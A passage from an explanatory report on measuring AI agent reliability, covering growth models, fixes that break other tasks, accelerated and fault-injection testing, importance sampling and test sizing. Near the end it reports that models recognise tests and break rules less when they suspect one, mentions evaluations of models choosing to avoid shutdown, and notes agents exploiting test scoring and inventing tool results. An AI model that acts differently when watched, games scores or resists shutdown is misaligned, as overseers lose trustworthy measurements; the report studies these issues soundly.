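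The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 56 to 381 hours, even though the trend is fairly clear. The choice of model matters as much. The table shows four models fitted to the same eight failures by maximum likelihood. The last column assumes that fixing continues.

| Model | Current MTBF | Expected failures in the next 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crow-AMSAA | 128 hours | 3.2 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 219 hours | 1.6 |
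| Goel-Okumoto | 358 hours | 0.5 |
| Jelinski-Moranda | Infinite | 0 |

The best Jelinski-Moranda fit has eight faults, all of them now fixed, so it predicts that the agent will never fail again. A fit with nine faults makes the data about half as probable and gives an MTBF of 207 hours. The other three models also fit almost equally well. The best of them, Musa-Okumoto, makes the data only about 2.5 times as probable as the worst, Goel-Okumoto.

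Eight failures are too few to show which model is right, so the analyst has to choose the one whose assumptions about faults are most plausible. Adams's data support models with a long tail of small faults, such as Crow-AMSAA and Musa-Okumoto. Tian suggests giving a range from several models instead of a single estimate, and checking the unit of time when a model fits badly. For an agent that mostly does short jobs, counting runs may work better than counting hours.

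A company that needs a figure for a contract should stop changing the agent and test the final version again. In 500 hours, that version would fail about four times if its MTBF were 128 hours, and once or twice if it were 358 hours. One test would still leave some doubt, but its result wouldn't depend on assumptions about how fixes affect reliability.

### When a fix breaks something else

Most growth models assume that developers remove each fault as soon as it appears and add no new ones. A common correction to the Jelinski-Moranda model replaces $i-1$, the number of attempted fixes, with $p(i-1)$, where $p$ is the chance that a fix works. If each attempt also has a chance $q$ of adding a similar fault, it removes $p-q$ faults on average. If 70% of the attempted fixes to an agent work and 30% add a similar fault, the agent improves at 40% of the ideal pace.

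The National Research Council considers this a serious weakness even for conventional software. Fixes sometimes introduce defects, so reliability often does not rise steadily, and the council considers growth models of limited use at best for predicting the reliability of software under development.

Agents are probably more exposed to the problem than ordinary software. A programmer can often confine a repair to one function, but an agent reads the same standing instructions for every task, and retraining changes parameters that all its tasks share. The previous section described two measured cases, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short and Ishmam and Marino's training on an old website design. Pan and colleagues describe another case from 2025, in which researchers repeatedly retrained an image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. Its accuracy could fall and later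 recover, so a curve that only improves would not have shown the falls.

An overall score can hide tasks that a fix has broken. Suppose an agent passes 170 of 200 test tasks before a prompt edit and 176 after it. The six-task gain might consist of 14 newly passing tasks and 8 newly failing ones. If the edit made no difference overall, each of these 22 changes would be equally likely to be a new pass or a new failure, and a split at least this favourable would occur 14% of the time. The gain is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

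The eight new failures are not clear evidence of harm either, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Developers can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If about eight tasks switch from pass to fail between those runs, the edit may have broken nothing. If only one does, developers should look at the eight newly failing tasks before releasing the edit.

### When there was no fault to fix

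Because a model's output is partly random, an agent may fail a task in one run out of five without any single fault causing the failures. Developers may still be able to lower that rate, for example by adding a check, but one successful rerun doesn't confirm that the fix worked.

Suppose each of 100 tasks has a 20% chance of failing every time it runs. In the first test, 20 tasks fail. Developers make a prompt change that has no effect and rerun only those 20 tasks, and 16 pass. The change appears to have fixed 80% of the failures. If the developers reran all 100 tasks, they would see that it hadn't helped, because about 20 would fail, most of them tasks that passed the first time.

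To confirm a fix for a task that the agent fails 20% of the time, developers need 14 successful reruns in a row, because an unrepaired agent would do that by chance less than 5% of the time. If the original failure rate is 5%, they need 59. A fix to a program that checks the agent's work is easier to confirm, because the program usually behaves the same way every time.

Growth charts can mislead in a similar way if developers count each kind of failure only once. Suppose an agent has 20 faults that each cause a failure every 50 hours. After 100 hours of testing, developers have seen about 17 of them, and new ones seldom appear. The chart levels off as a Goel-Okumoto curve would. But if none of the repairs worked, the agent still fails every two and a half hours. The count must therefore include repeated failures.

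### Replacing the model

Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may not apply after a prompt, tool, policy or model changes, so developers should document each change and retest whatever it affects. Reliability growth models combine failures from many versions, so a strict reading of this warning would rule them out. But they require only that each fix leave most of the product unchanged.

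A corrected tool description plausibly meets that condition, but a new language model does not, because it may fail on different tasks for different reasons. If the company with the purchasing agent switches models at hour 500, it should start a new count instead of carrying over the 128 hours. Its test tasks and tool repairs remain useful. To decide whether an edit counts as a fix or a new product, the company can look at which test results changed. Changes only on the tasks the edit was meant to help suggest a fix, while changes across the whole test suggest a new product.

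The distinction becomes harder to apply when an agent edits its own instructions or stores new skills. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change the agent keeps as a repair, with its own version number, and testing it independently. A higher score alone is not enough evidence of improvement, since the agent may have learned to exploit how the test awards points.

### Harder work for a trusted agent

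Staff who see an agent improve tend to give it harder work, which can hide real gains in reliability. Suppose an agent fails once per 100 hours of routine work and once per 10 hours of difficult work. At first, difficult work takes up 10% of its time, and the overall MTBF is 53 hours. Developers then halve both failure rates, and staff raise the share of difficult work to 50%. The overall MTBF falls to 36 hours.

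Recalculating the later figure with the original mix of work gives 105 hours, which correctly shows that the MTBF has doubled. Developers should report both figures, because the 105 hours measure the effect of the fixes and staff can use the 36 hours to judge how often to expect a failure now.

### Growth models and self-driving cars

The closest precedent with public data comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report mileage and disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. In 2018 Robert Merkel fitted two reliability growth models to the records of two companies and found that the Musa-Okumoto model estimated reliability well and predicted it reasonably well.

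*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes forecasts based on 51 months of data from Waymo. The researchers improved these forecasts by recalibration, which means measuring the errors in a model's past forecasts and adjusting later ones to correct for them. An agent developer could do the same after a few months of forecasts.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2021) fitted several growth curves to disengagements from four companies, adjusting for how far each vehicle drove, and found reliability growth for some of them. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the data, which cover December 2017 to November 2019, with a simpler model of monthly disengagements per mile. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

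| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Cruise and Pony AI improved, while Waymo and Zoox showed no clear trend. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements, without accounting for mileage, would have been badly wrong. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, and Zoox had about a quarter as many but a rate seven times as high as Waymo's.

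The monthly results also varied more than a simple random process would produce, with variance around the trend about twice the expected amount for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI. After accounting for this, Waymo's slight apparent improvement was inconclusive. An agent's failures may cluster just as much, for example when a tool breaks for a day, so an analyst should measure the extra variation and widen the intervals to match.

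The 2020 work stresses that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, and Pan and colleagues add that it misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A company could also lower the rate by choosing easier roads, without making its cars safer. Developers who count how often staff step in to correct an agent face the same problem. If staff stop checking the agent's work, they will step in less and the agent will appear to improve.

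Even this kind of record is missing for agents in service. Pan and colleagues call for a shared collection that links each failure to how much the agent had run, its version, its tools and the repair. Existing collections of incident reports can't supply a failure rate because they don't record how much the agents ran. Until such data appear, a company has to test growth models on its own logs.

### A growth formula without any repairs

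*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) appears to give the Goel-Okumoto model a basis in how agents work. It represents a run as a chain of states, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying. The probability of each move depends only on the current state, and the run ends in success or failure.

They then consider a chain with a single working state. At each step, the run succeeds with probability $\mu$, fails with probability $\varepsilon$ or continues. The chance that it has succeeded by step $d$ is

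$$R(d) = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\varepsilon}\left[1 - (1-\mu-\varepsilon)^d\right]$$

If the chance of success at each step is small and the chance of failure is much smaller, the fraction in front approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches $1 - e^{-\mu d}$, which is the Goel-Okumoto curve with $a = 1$. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of success and a 0.01% chance of failure, both formulas give 63% of runs succeeding by step 100.

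The derivation is correct, but it doesn't describe reliability growth. In the Goel-Okumoto model, $t$ is testing time during which developers repair the product, and the curve counts the failures they have seen. In the limit that Tran-Truong and Le derive, $d$ is the number of steps in one run, and the curve gives the chance that the run has finished successfully. Nobody repairs anything between steps. If the company ran the same agent again next month, it would get the same curve, whereas a growth model would predict fewer failures.

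The two formulas match because each describes waiting for an event with a constant chance per unit of time. The event is finding a fault in one and completing a task in the other. A developer who fitted the formula to an agent's steps would learn how quickly the agent finishes, not whether fixes to the agent work.

Another result in the paper is more useful for planning fixes because it lets developers estimate how much a local change would alter the overall success rate before they rerun the benchmark. Suppose a run meets a tool error 0.5 times on average, and 40% of these errors end the run. A new fallback would send half of those run-ending errors, or 20% of all tool errors, back to planning, from which 80% of runs succeed. The estimated gain is 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 8 percentage points. The estimate works best for small changes, and developers still have to test the actual change.

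Tran-Truong and Le tested the method on simulated runs. They generated 400 runs for each of seven imitation agent frameworks, fitted the chain to half of them and predicted the rest. The predicted success curves were never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. Because the simulated runs came from chains of the kind the method assumes, the test shows that the method can recover such a chain but doesn't establish that real agents behave like one. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge this and leave tests on real runs to future work.

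### Progress from one model to the next

News about AI progress usually compares successive models rather than tracking fixes to one product. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the time horizons of frontier models doubling every four months, a pace that would increase them 64-fold in two years. The November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

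The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the same tenfold increase does not always represent the same amount of progress.

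Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found much slower progress in reliability as they define it. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Over those two years, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its results, improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, but consistency improved little.

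Both findings can be true because Rabanser and colleagues score reliability separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its consistency is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

As models advance, average consistency on a fixed test can fall before it rises, because tasks pass from never solved through sometimes solved to always solved. For example, an old model that always solves 20 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 80 has a 20% success rate and perfect consistency. A newer model that always solves 60 and solves the other 40 half the time has an 80% success rate, but with many runs per task its consistency falls to 0.6. Most users would prefer the newer model, although they would have to check its work on those 40 tasks.

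The robustness scores behave similarly, because they compare a model with its normal performance. Suppose rewording the instructions lowers an old model's success rate from 40% to 36% and a newer model's from 80% to 72%. Both models score 0.9 for robustness, even though the old one fails 64% of the reworded tasks and the newer one fails 28%.

The study also has some limitations. With only five runs, a task that an agent solves half the time scores 0.2 on average rather than 0, which blurs the differences between models. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting. This may have made models without reasoning look more consistent by comparison, although reasoning models still generally scored as more reliable. The study's tasks also differ from METR's, which are mostly technical.

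A new model's longer horizon is a good reason for an operator to try it, but not evidence that it will fail less often on the operator's own work. To check that, the operator should run the old and new configurations several times on the same tasks and count how many tasks each one completes on every run, because those are the tasks the operator can most safely leave unchecked.

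## Shortening the test with harsher or faster conditions

The purchasing agent in the previous section failed eight times in 500 hours of testing. An agent that fails on average once in 5,000 hours would have a 90% chance of finishing the same test without a failure, and its developers would learn little about how often it fails or why. Hardware makers face this problem on a larger scale. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) mentions satellites whose components must work for 10 or 15 years, but there may be only eight months to test them.

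In accelerated life testing, engineers raise a stress such as temperature or voltage so that failures come sooner, record those failures, and use a physical law to convert the results to normal conditions.

### From hours in an oven to years of use

For heat, the usual law is the Arrhenius equation, which describes how the speed of a chemical reaction rises with temperature. It gives the acceleration factor, the ratio of lifetime in normal use to lifetime in the test:

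$$\text{AF} = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

The temperatures are in kelvin, and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy $E_a$ measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat.

Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* explains how the chipmaker applies the equation. The company runs chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C to represent use at 55°C, and assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The exponent is 8,123 × 0.000536 = 4.35, and the factor is $e^{4.35}$, or about 78. A thousand hours at 125°C therefore count as almost nine years of use at 55°C, and testing 100 chips for that long counts as 7.8 million hours.

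The result depends heavily on the activation energy. At 0.6 eV the factor would be 42, and at 0.8 eV it would be 145, so the same test could be equivalent to between 4.2 and 14.5 million hours.

A single factor is also valid only if heat shortens every lifetime by the same proportion, so that a chip's chance of failing within 100 hours in the oven equals its chance of failing within 7,800 hours of use. This is plausible only if chips fail through the same physical mechanism in the oven as in service.

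Engineers can also speed up a test by using the product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months. Calculating this factor of 14 requires no chemical model, only the ratio of the two usage rates, but it assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace. For a toaster, the equivalent assumption holds only if it cools down between slices. It fails for some parts of copying machines, which last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

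### Where the conversion breaks down

Very harsh conditions can cause failures that would never occur in use. In a test of light-emitting diodes described by Escobar and Meeker, a new kind of failure appeared at the highest temperature and current. When engineers included those data, they got physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use.

Even when all the failures are genuine, they may not speed up equally. Suppose a chip can fail by corrosion, which the oven speeds up by a factor of 78, or by cracking, which it speeds up by a factor of 6.5. Of ten failures in the oven, nine come from corrosion and one from cracking. Converting each type with its own factor shows that cracking causes 57% of failures in normal use. The true failure rate is about twice what an engineer would get by applying the factor of 78 to all ten.

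Such errors rarely show up in the data, because nearly all the failures happen far from normal conditions. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers wanted to know how long an electronic device would last at 10°C. During the test, 14 of 15 devices failed at 80°C but none of 30 failed at 10°C, so the estimate for 10°C rested on the assumed law. Escobar and Meeker cite R. A. Evans, who considered acceleration factors of 10 reasonable but dismissed much larger ones as "lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". By that standard, a chipmaker needs good physical evidence for a factor of 78.

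Meeker and co-authors later described other pitfalls, including running accelerated tests on whole systems and ignoring the time a product spends idle. Both are relevant to agents, which are systems of many parts and often spend hours waiting for a reply.

Some harsh tests are meant to find weaknesses in a design rather than estimate its lifetime. In highly accelerated life testing (HALT), engineers shake, heat and cool a few units until they break, then look for the cause. If the same failure could occur in use, they change the design. They have to judge this carefully. One manufacturer made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have happened outside the test. After a design change, the test data describe an older version of the product.

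People sometimes use HALT to claim a reliability figure anyway. Thomas, in *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, describes the extreme case, in which a handful of units survive one very high stress and someone declares that this demonstrates the product's reliability. The claim depends on knowing how the stress affects the chance of failure, which the test itself doesn't establish.

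### Faster and longer runs for agents

No equivalent of the Arrhenius equation exists for agents, so developers have to judge each way of speeding up a test by whether it keeps the causes of failure the same.

The easiest way to shorten a test is to run many copies of the agent in parallel. A thousand copies working for an hour produce a thousand hours of exposure under normal conditions, with the usual kinds of failure, but no copy runs past the first hour. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour during the first 20 hours of a run and 0.1 per hour after that. The thousand one-hour runs would produce about one failure, which suggests a 96% chance of completing a 40-hour job, but the real chance is 13%. Developers can run a hundred 40-hour jobs at once, but the test will still take 40 hours. Running copies in parallel also can't show how the agent will cope with next year's websites.

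Simulating time shortens a test by cutting out the hours an agent spends waiting. Suppose an agent corresponds with suppliers for 30 days and takes 20 steps a day, each lasting half a minute. If a simulator delivers every reply at once, the 600 steps take five hours instead of 720, so the test runs 144 times faster. Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine simulation compresses months of business the same way.

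As with the washing machine, the factor is valid for failures that depend on the number of steps. It doesn't cover expired passwords, changed prices or other effects of passing time unless the simulator reproduces them. A test without idle time would have missed Anthropic's bug in idle coding sessions. The simulated suppliers also have to write like real ones.

Developers might instead start the agent with a long history, to imitate a run that has already lasted 20 hours. Padding the history with irrelevant text imitates such a run poorly, because the text lacks the agent's earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues found can make further mistakes more likely.

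Saved histories from real runs are better. Developers could run ten jobs for 20 hours, save each agent's history and the state of its tools, and start 50 copies from each saved point. If each copy runs for two more hours, the test takes 1,200 hours instead of the 11,000 needed for 500 complete 22-hour runs. Specialists in simulation call this splitting. It gives a fair estimate of the failure rate after hour 20, but the 500 continuations share only ten histories, so the analyst must resample whole histories when calculating a confidence interval.

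Harder tasks also produce more failures, but no single factor converts their failure rate into the rate on ordinary tasks. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, extra length hurt software work much more than document work. Longer tasks can also cause what the researchers call a meltdown, in which the agent stops making coherent progress and may repeat the same calls, contradict its earlier findings or invent tool results. They detected meltdowns by looking for a sudden rise in the disorder of the agent's tool choices over five steps, and found them in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Counting meltdowns on very long tasks therefore tells a developer little about errors in five-minute ones.

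### Breaking the tools on purpose

In fault injection, a program placed between the agent and its tools delays, blocks or alters some of the tools' replies. Netflix popularized a similar practice, chaos engineering, by deliberately causing failures in its own live systems.

In *ChaosLLM*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on software reliability, Iannillo tested agents built on three OpenAI models with five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or calculating a body mass index. Each run had one of five kinds of fault, which lasted for the whole run. Every combination of model, task and fault was run three times, for a total of 225 runs. The table combines the results for all three models.

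| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer without warning | Time limit exceeded | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |

Slightly wrong replies caused 24 of the 42 unannounced wrong answers, more than any other fault. Most runs with a hung tool reached the 60-second limit. In the 15 that succeeded, the tasks were easy enough for the agent to work out the answer without ever calling the tool, so these runs don't show that it can handle a hung tool.

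Across all the faults, the agents answered correctly in 66% of runs, but Iannillo used each fault equally often. If 90% of the faults in service were slow replies, 5% unreachable tools, 3% hung tools and 1% each of the other two, the same results would give an average of 96%. Without the real mix of faults, neither figure predicts performance in service.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with 1,280 runs in all. A program checked the outcome, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed flight. In the main experiments, Gupta reworded the requests and made roughly 15–20% of tool calls fail. For agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% under normal conditions to 84.0% under both stresses.

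Gupta concludes that rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls when it receives too many, do the most damage. With rate limits alone, 75 of 80 runs succeeded, compared with 79 of 80 with timeouts alone. This evidence is weak, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Gupta also advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production when a benchmark reports 90%. That advice depends on how often tools fail in production, which the benchmark didn't measure.

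Reflecting on failures didn't help agents recover in these tests. Agents with a simple loop of reasoning and action recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected recovered from 35 of 52. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) likewise reports that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable. Agents sometimes invented results even when they received an error message, and a truncated result gives them no message to reflect on.

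Injected faults lower performance much more in some studies than in others. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, most of the 15 models they tested did almost as well as without them. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026), average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 in an experiment with 1,350 combinations of conditions. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than one with 20 billion.

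The models, tasks and faults all differed. Iannillo and Owotogbe used mostly permanent faults, which retries cannot overcome. Doubling the fault rate and making each fault last longer are therefore different stresses, and a conversion for one does not apply to the other.

The timing of a fault also matters. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) ran 1,920 trials with at most one fault each, about halfway through, and later calls worked normally so that the agent could recover. No fault occurred in 226 of the trials, often because the agent never called the affected tool. The paper excluded these trials because they would have made the agents look more tolerant of faults than they were.

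*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead applies a fault probability at every tool step, which exposes longer tasks to more faults. At 20% per step, a three-step task has a 49% chance of at least one fault, and a ten-step task has an 89% chance. An analyst who overlooks this could mistake the effect of the extra faults for an effect of task length itself.

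These tests are most useful for finding and fixing weaknesses, much like HALT. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that records the replies from an agent's real tools, then reruns the agent with one reply altered. After changing the agent, a developer can repeat the same fault to see whether the change helped. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data rather than crashing, so a developer who watches only for crashes will miss them.

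Hostile users are an even harsher condition. Testers who try to trick an agent into paying a false refund may find a serious weakness in an afternoon, but their success rate is a poor guide to how the agent will perform with ordinary customers, who aren't trying to deceive it. Real attackers also change their methods once a company blocks the old ones. Milder changes are worth testing too. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions with the same meaning than in how well they handled broken tools.

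### Correcting for a harsher mix

A harsh test can produce a failure rate for normal use if the tester knows how much more common each condition was in the test than it is in service. The method is called importance sampling. If condition $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in service and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$P(\text{failure}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

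Here $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. A condition that is 20 times as common in the test produces 20 times as many failures, and each counts one-twentieth as much, so the estimate is right on average. The test must include every condition under which a failure is possible.

Suppose an agent makes five tool calls per run, and 1% of calls time out in service. Developers raise the timeout rate to 20% in a test of 1,000 runs. The weight is $(0.99/0.80)^5 = 2.90$ for a run without timeouts and $(0.01/0.20)(0.99/0.80)^4 = 0.117$ for a run with one timeout.

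| Timeouts in the run | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 328 | 7 | 2.90 | 20.3 |
| One | 410 | 82 | 0.117 | 9.6 |
| Two or more | 262 | 131 | 0.005 or less | 0.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | | 30.4 |

The agent failed in 22% of test runs, but its estimated failure rate in service is 3%, with about a third of the failures in service expected in runs that have a timeout. If the logs later show that 3% of calls time out, the developers can reweight the same test runs to get a new estimate of 4.9% without testing again.

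The gain applies only to the condition that the developers made more common. A thousand ordinary runs would include only about ten failures with a timeout, so the test measures that part of the failure rate about three times as precisely as ordinary runs would. The overall estimate of 3% is less precise than one from ordinary runs, because two-thirds of it is based on only seven failures. Developers should also run the agent without injected faults. They should check whether real timeouts come in clusters too, since the calculation assumes that each call fails independently.

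Much larger gains are possible when failures are very rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues tested simulated self-driving cars among other vehicles whose normal behaviour they knew from recorded traffic. A neural network controlled when the most dangerous nearby vehicle made a hostile move, such as cutting in, while the other vehicles drove normally.

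Such a network is hard to train because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, a method they call dense learning. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the critical moments learned to cause crashes.

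On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in normal traffic and once in 310 with the trained opponent. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million normal tests but about 91,000 accelerated ones, or about 2,100 times fewer. This saving was smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in crash rate because the accelerated crashes carried unequal weights, so the estimate required about 290 of them instead of 30.

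The method also worked with a real car driving among virtual vehicles on a test track. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway course and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic.

An agent's developers could train a simulated customer in the same way, but they would struggle to calculate the weights. Feng and colleagues could take the probability of each manoeuvre from recorded traffic, whereas nobody has comparable probabilities for every message a customer might write. If a language model plays the customer, developers may be able to calculate how likely it was to write each message, but the result then applies to that simulated customer rather than to real ones. Importance sampling is practical today for conditions whose frequency developers can count, such as timeouts, types of task and languages.

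### Forecasting from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) keeps the test conditions unchanged and extrapolates to a larger number of requests. A model's answer to the same request varies, so every request has some probability of producing a given bad result. Even if none of 1,000 test requests produces it, some will have had a higher probability of doing so than others, and the highest probabilities help predict what to expect among 100,000 requests.

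If $p_n$ is the probability that only one request in $n$ reaches, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + d\ln n$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million of making an agent pay the wrong account, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of $-\ln p_n$ then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Along the line, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 6.1 for one request in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would therefore have a probability of about 1.7%.

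Small probabilities can add up even when no single request is likely to cause the mistake. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing it, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 requests from samples of 900 were that close 86% of the time.

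The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least three powers of ten on average. For someone deciding whether a release is safe, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a normal distribution.

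Jones and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 sets of standing instructions to see whether any would lead a model to choose options such as avoiding shutdown. The method's estimates of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so the model never had to carry out a long task.

The main obstacle for agents is the number of runs required. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a specific answer in one pass through the model. An agent's failure depends on a whole run, so developers would have to repeat each task many times. Running a thousand tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and most failure probabilities below 1% would still show up as zero. The forecast also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test. Developers can use it as a warning that a failure is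 likely to appear at scale, but it is too rough for a contract that promises a particular failure rate.

### When the product can recognise the test

All these methods assume that the product doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. A chip responds to heat the same way in a laboratory oven as in a hot engine compartment. Products with software can break this assumption, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

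An agent can respond this way without being programmed to. Since 2025, researchers have found that leading language models can tell test material from real use considerably better than chance. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In several safety evaluations, models that did so broke rules less often, and some models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing a test. The size of the effect varies between models and tests, so there is no general correction for it.

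Suppose an agent breaks a spending rule in 4% of real runs, but recognises half of its test runs as tests and breaks the rule in only 1% of those. The measured failure rate will be 2.5%, and a larger test will make developers more confident in that figure without correcting it. Testing can also overstate the failure rate if an agent takes fewer precautions because it concludes that the money isn't real.

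Harsher or faster conditions can make an agent more likely to suspect a test, because they often look artificial. In ordinary work, an agent may never have a fifth of its tool calls fail or get a supplier's reply within a second. This suspicion probably has little effect on errors such as misread invoices and arithmetic slips. It is a greater concern for actions that the agent could choose to avoid, such as breaking a rule or concealing a mistake.

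Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real work with its original names, files and delays. They can also compare failure rates in the test with those in the first stage of a release. They can search the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Which factors an operator can use

Only some of these methods let an operator convert test results into a failure rate for normal use, and each conversion covers a limited set of failures.

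| Method | Conversion to normal use | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | Add up the hours | Jobs no longer than the runs tested |
| Simulated time | Time in service divided by time in the test | Failures depend on steps, not on the calendar |
| Continuing from saved histories | Count failures after the saved point | Enough independent histories |
| Injected faults with known frequencies | Importance weights | Injected faults behave like real ones |
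| Forecasts from the worst cases | Rough, often within a factor of ten | Later requests resemble those in the test |
| Padded inputs, harder tasks, hostile users | None at present | Useful for finding faults |

An operator should check any conversion factor against some ordinary operation before relying on it. If a simulated-time test implies one failure per 500 hours, 1,000 hours of normal work should produce about two. If the factor were correct, eight or more failures would occur in only about one in 900 such checks, so an operator who sees that many should stop using the factor and find out which failures the simulation left out.

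## Working out how much testing a reliability target needs

A developer with no trustworthy way to shorten a test has to demonstrate reliability with ordinary runs. A short formula gives the number of runs required if they are independent and resemble the agent's work in service. Tests of agents often violate both conditions.

### Tests that allow no failures

In the simplest plan, the developer fixes the number of runs in advance and accepts the agent only if every run succeeds. An agent that succeeds in a share $R$ of its runs passes $n$ of them in a row with probability $R^n$. To support a claim of reliability $R$ with confidence $C$, the test must be long enough that an agent exactly at $R$ would pass with a probability of at most $1-C$:

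$$R^n \le 1-C, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, $n$ is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, so the developer needs 299 runs without a failure. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 runs, and each additional nine multiplies the number of runs by about ten. The number of runs is approximately three divided by the failure rate. The same approximation works for hours, so showing an MTBF of 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure.

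The 95% describes how the test performs over many agents. A developer who ran the 299-run test on many agents with a true failure rate of 1% would wrongly accept about one in twenty. The chance that a particular agent meets the target also depends on how likely it seemed to meet it before the test.

A single failure ends this test, which makes it hard on good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs is ten times better than the 99% target requires, yet it has only a 74% chance of passing. Allowing a failure or two is fairer but takes more runs:

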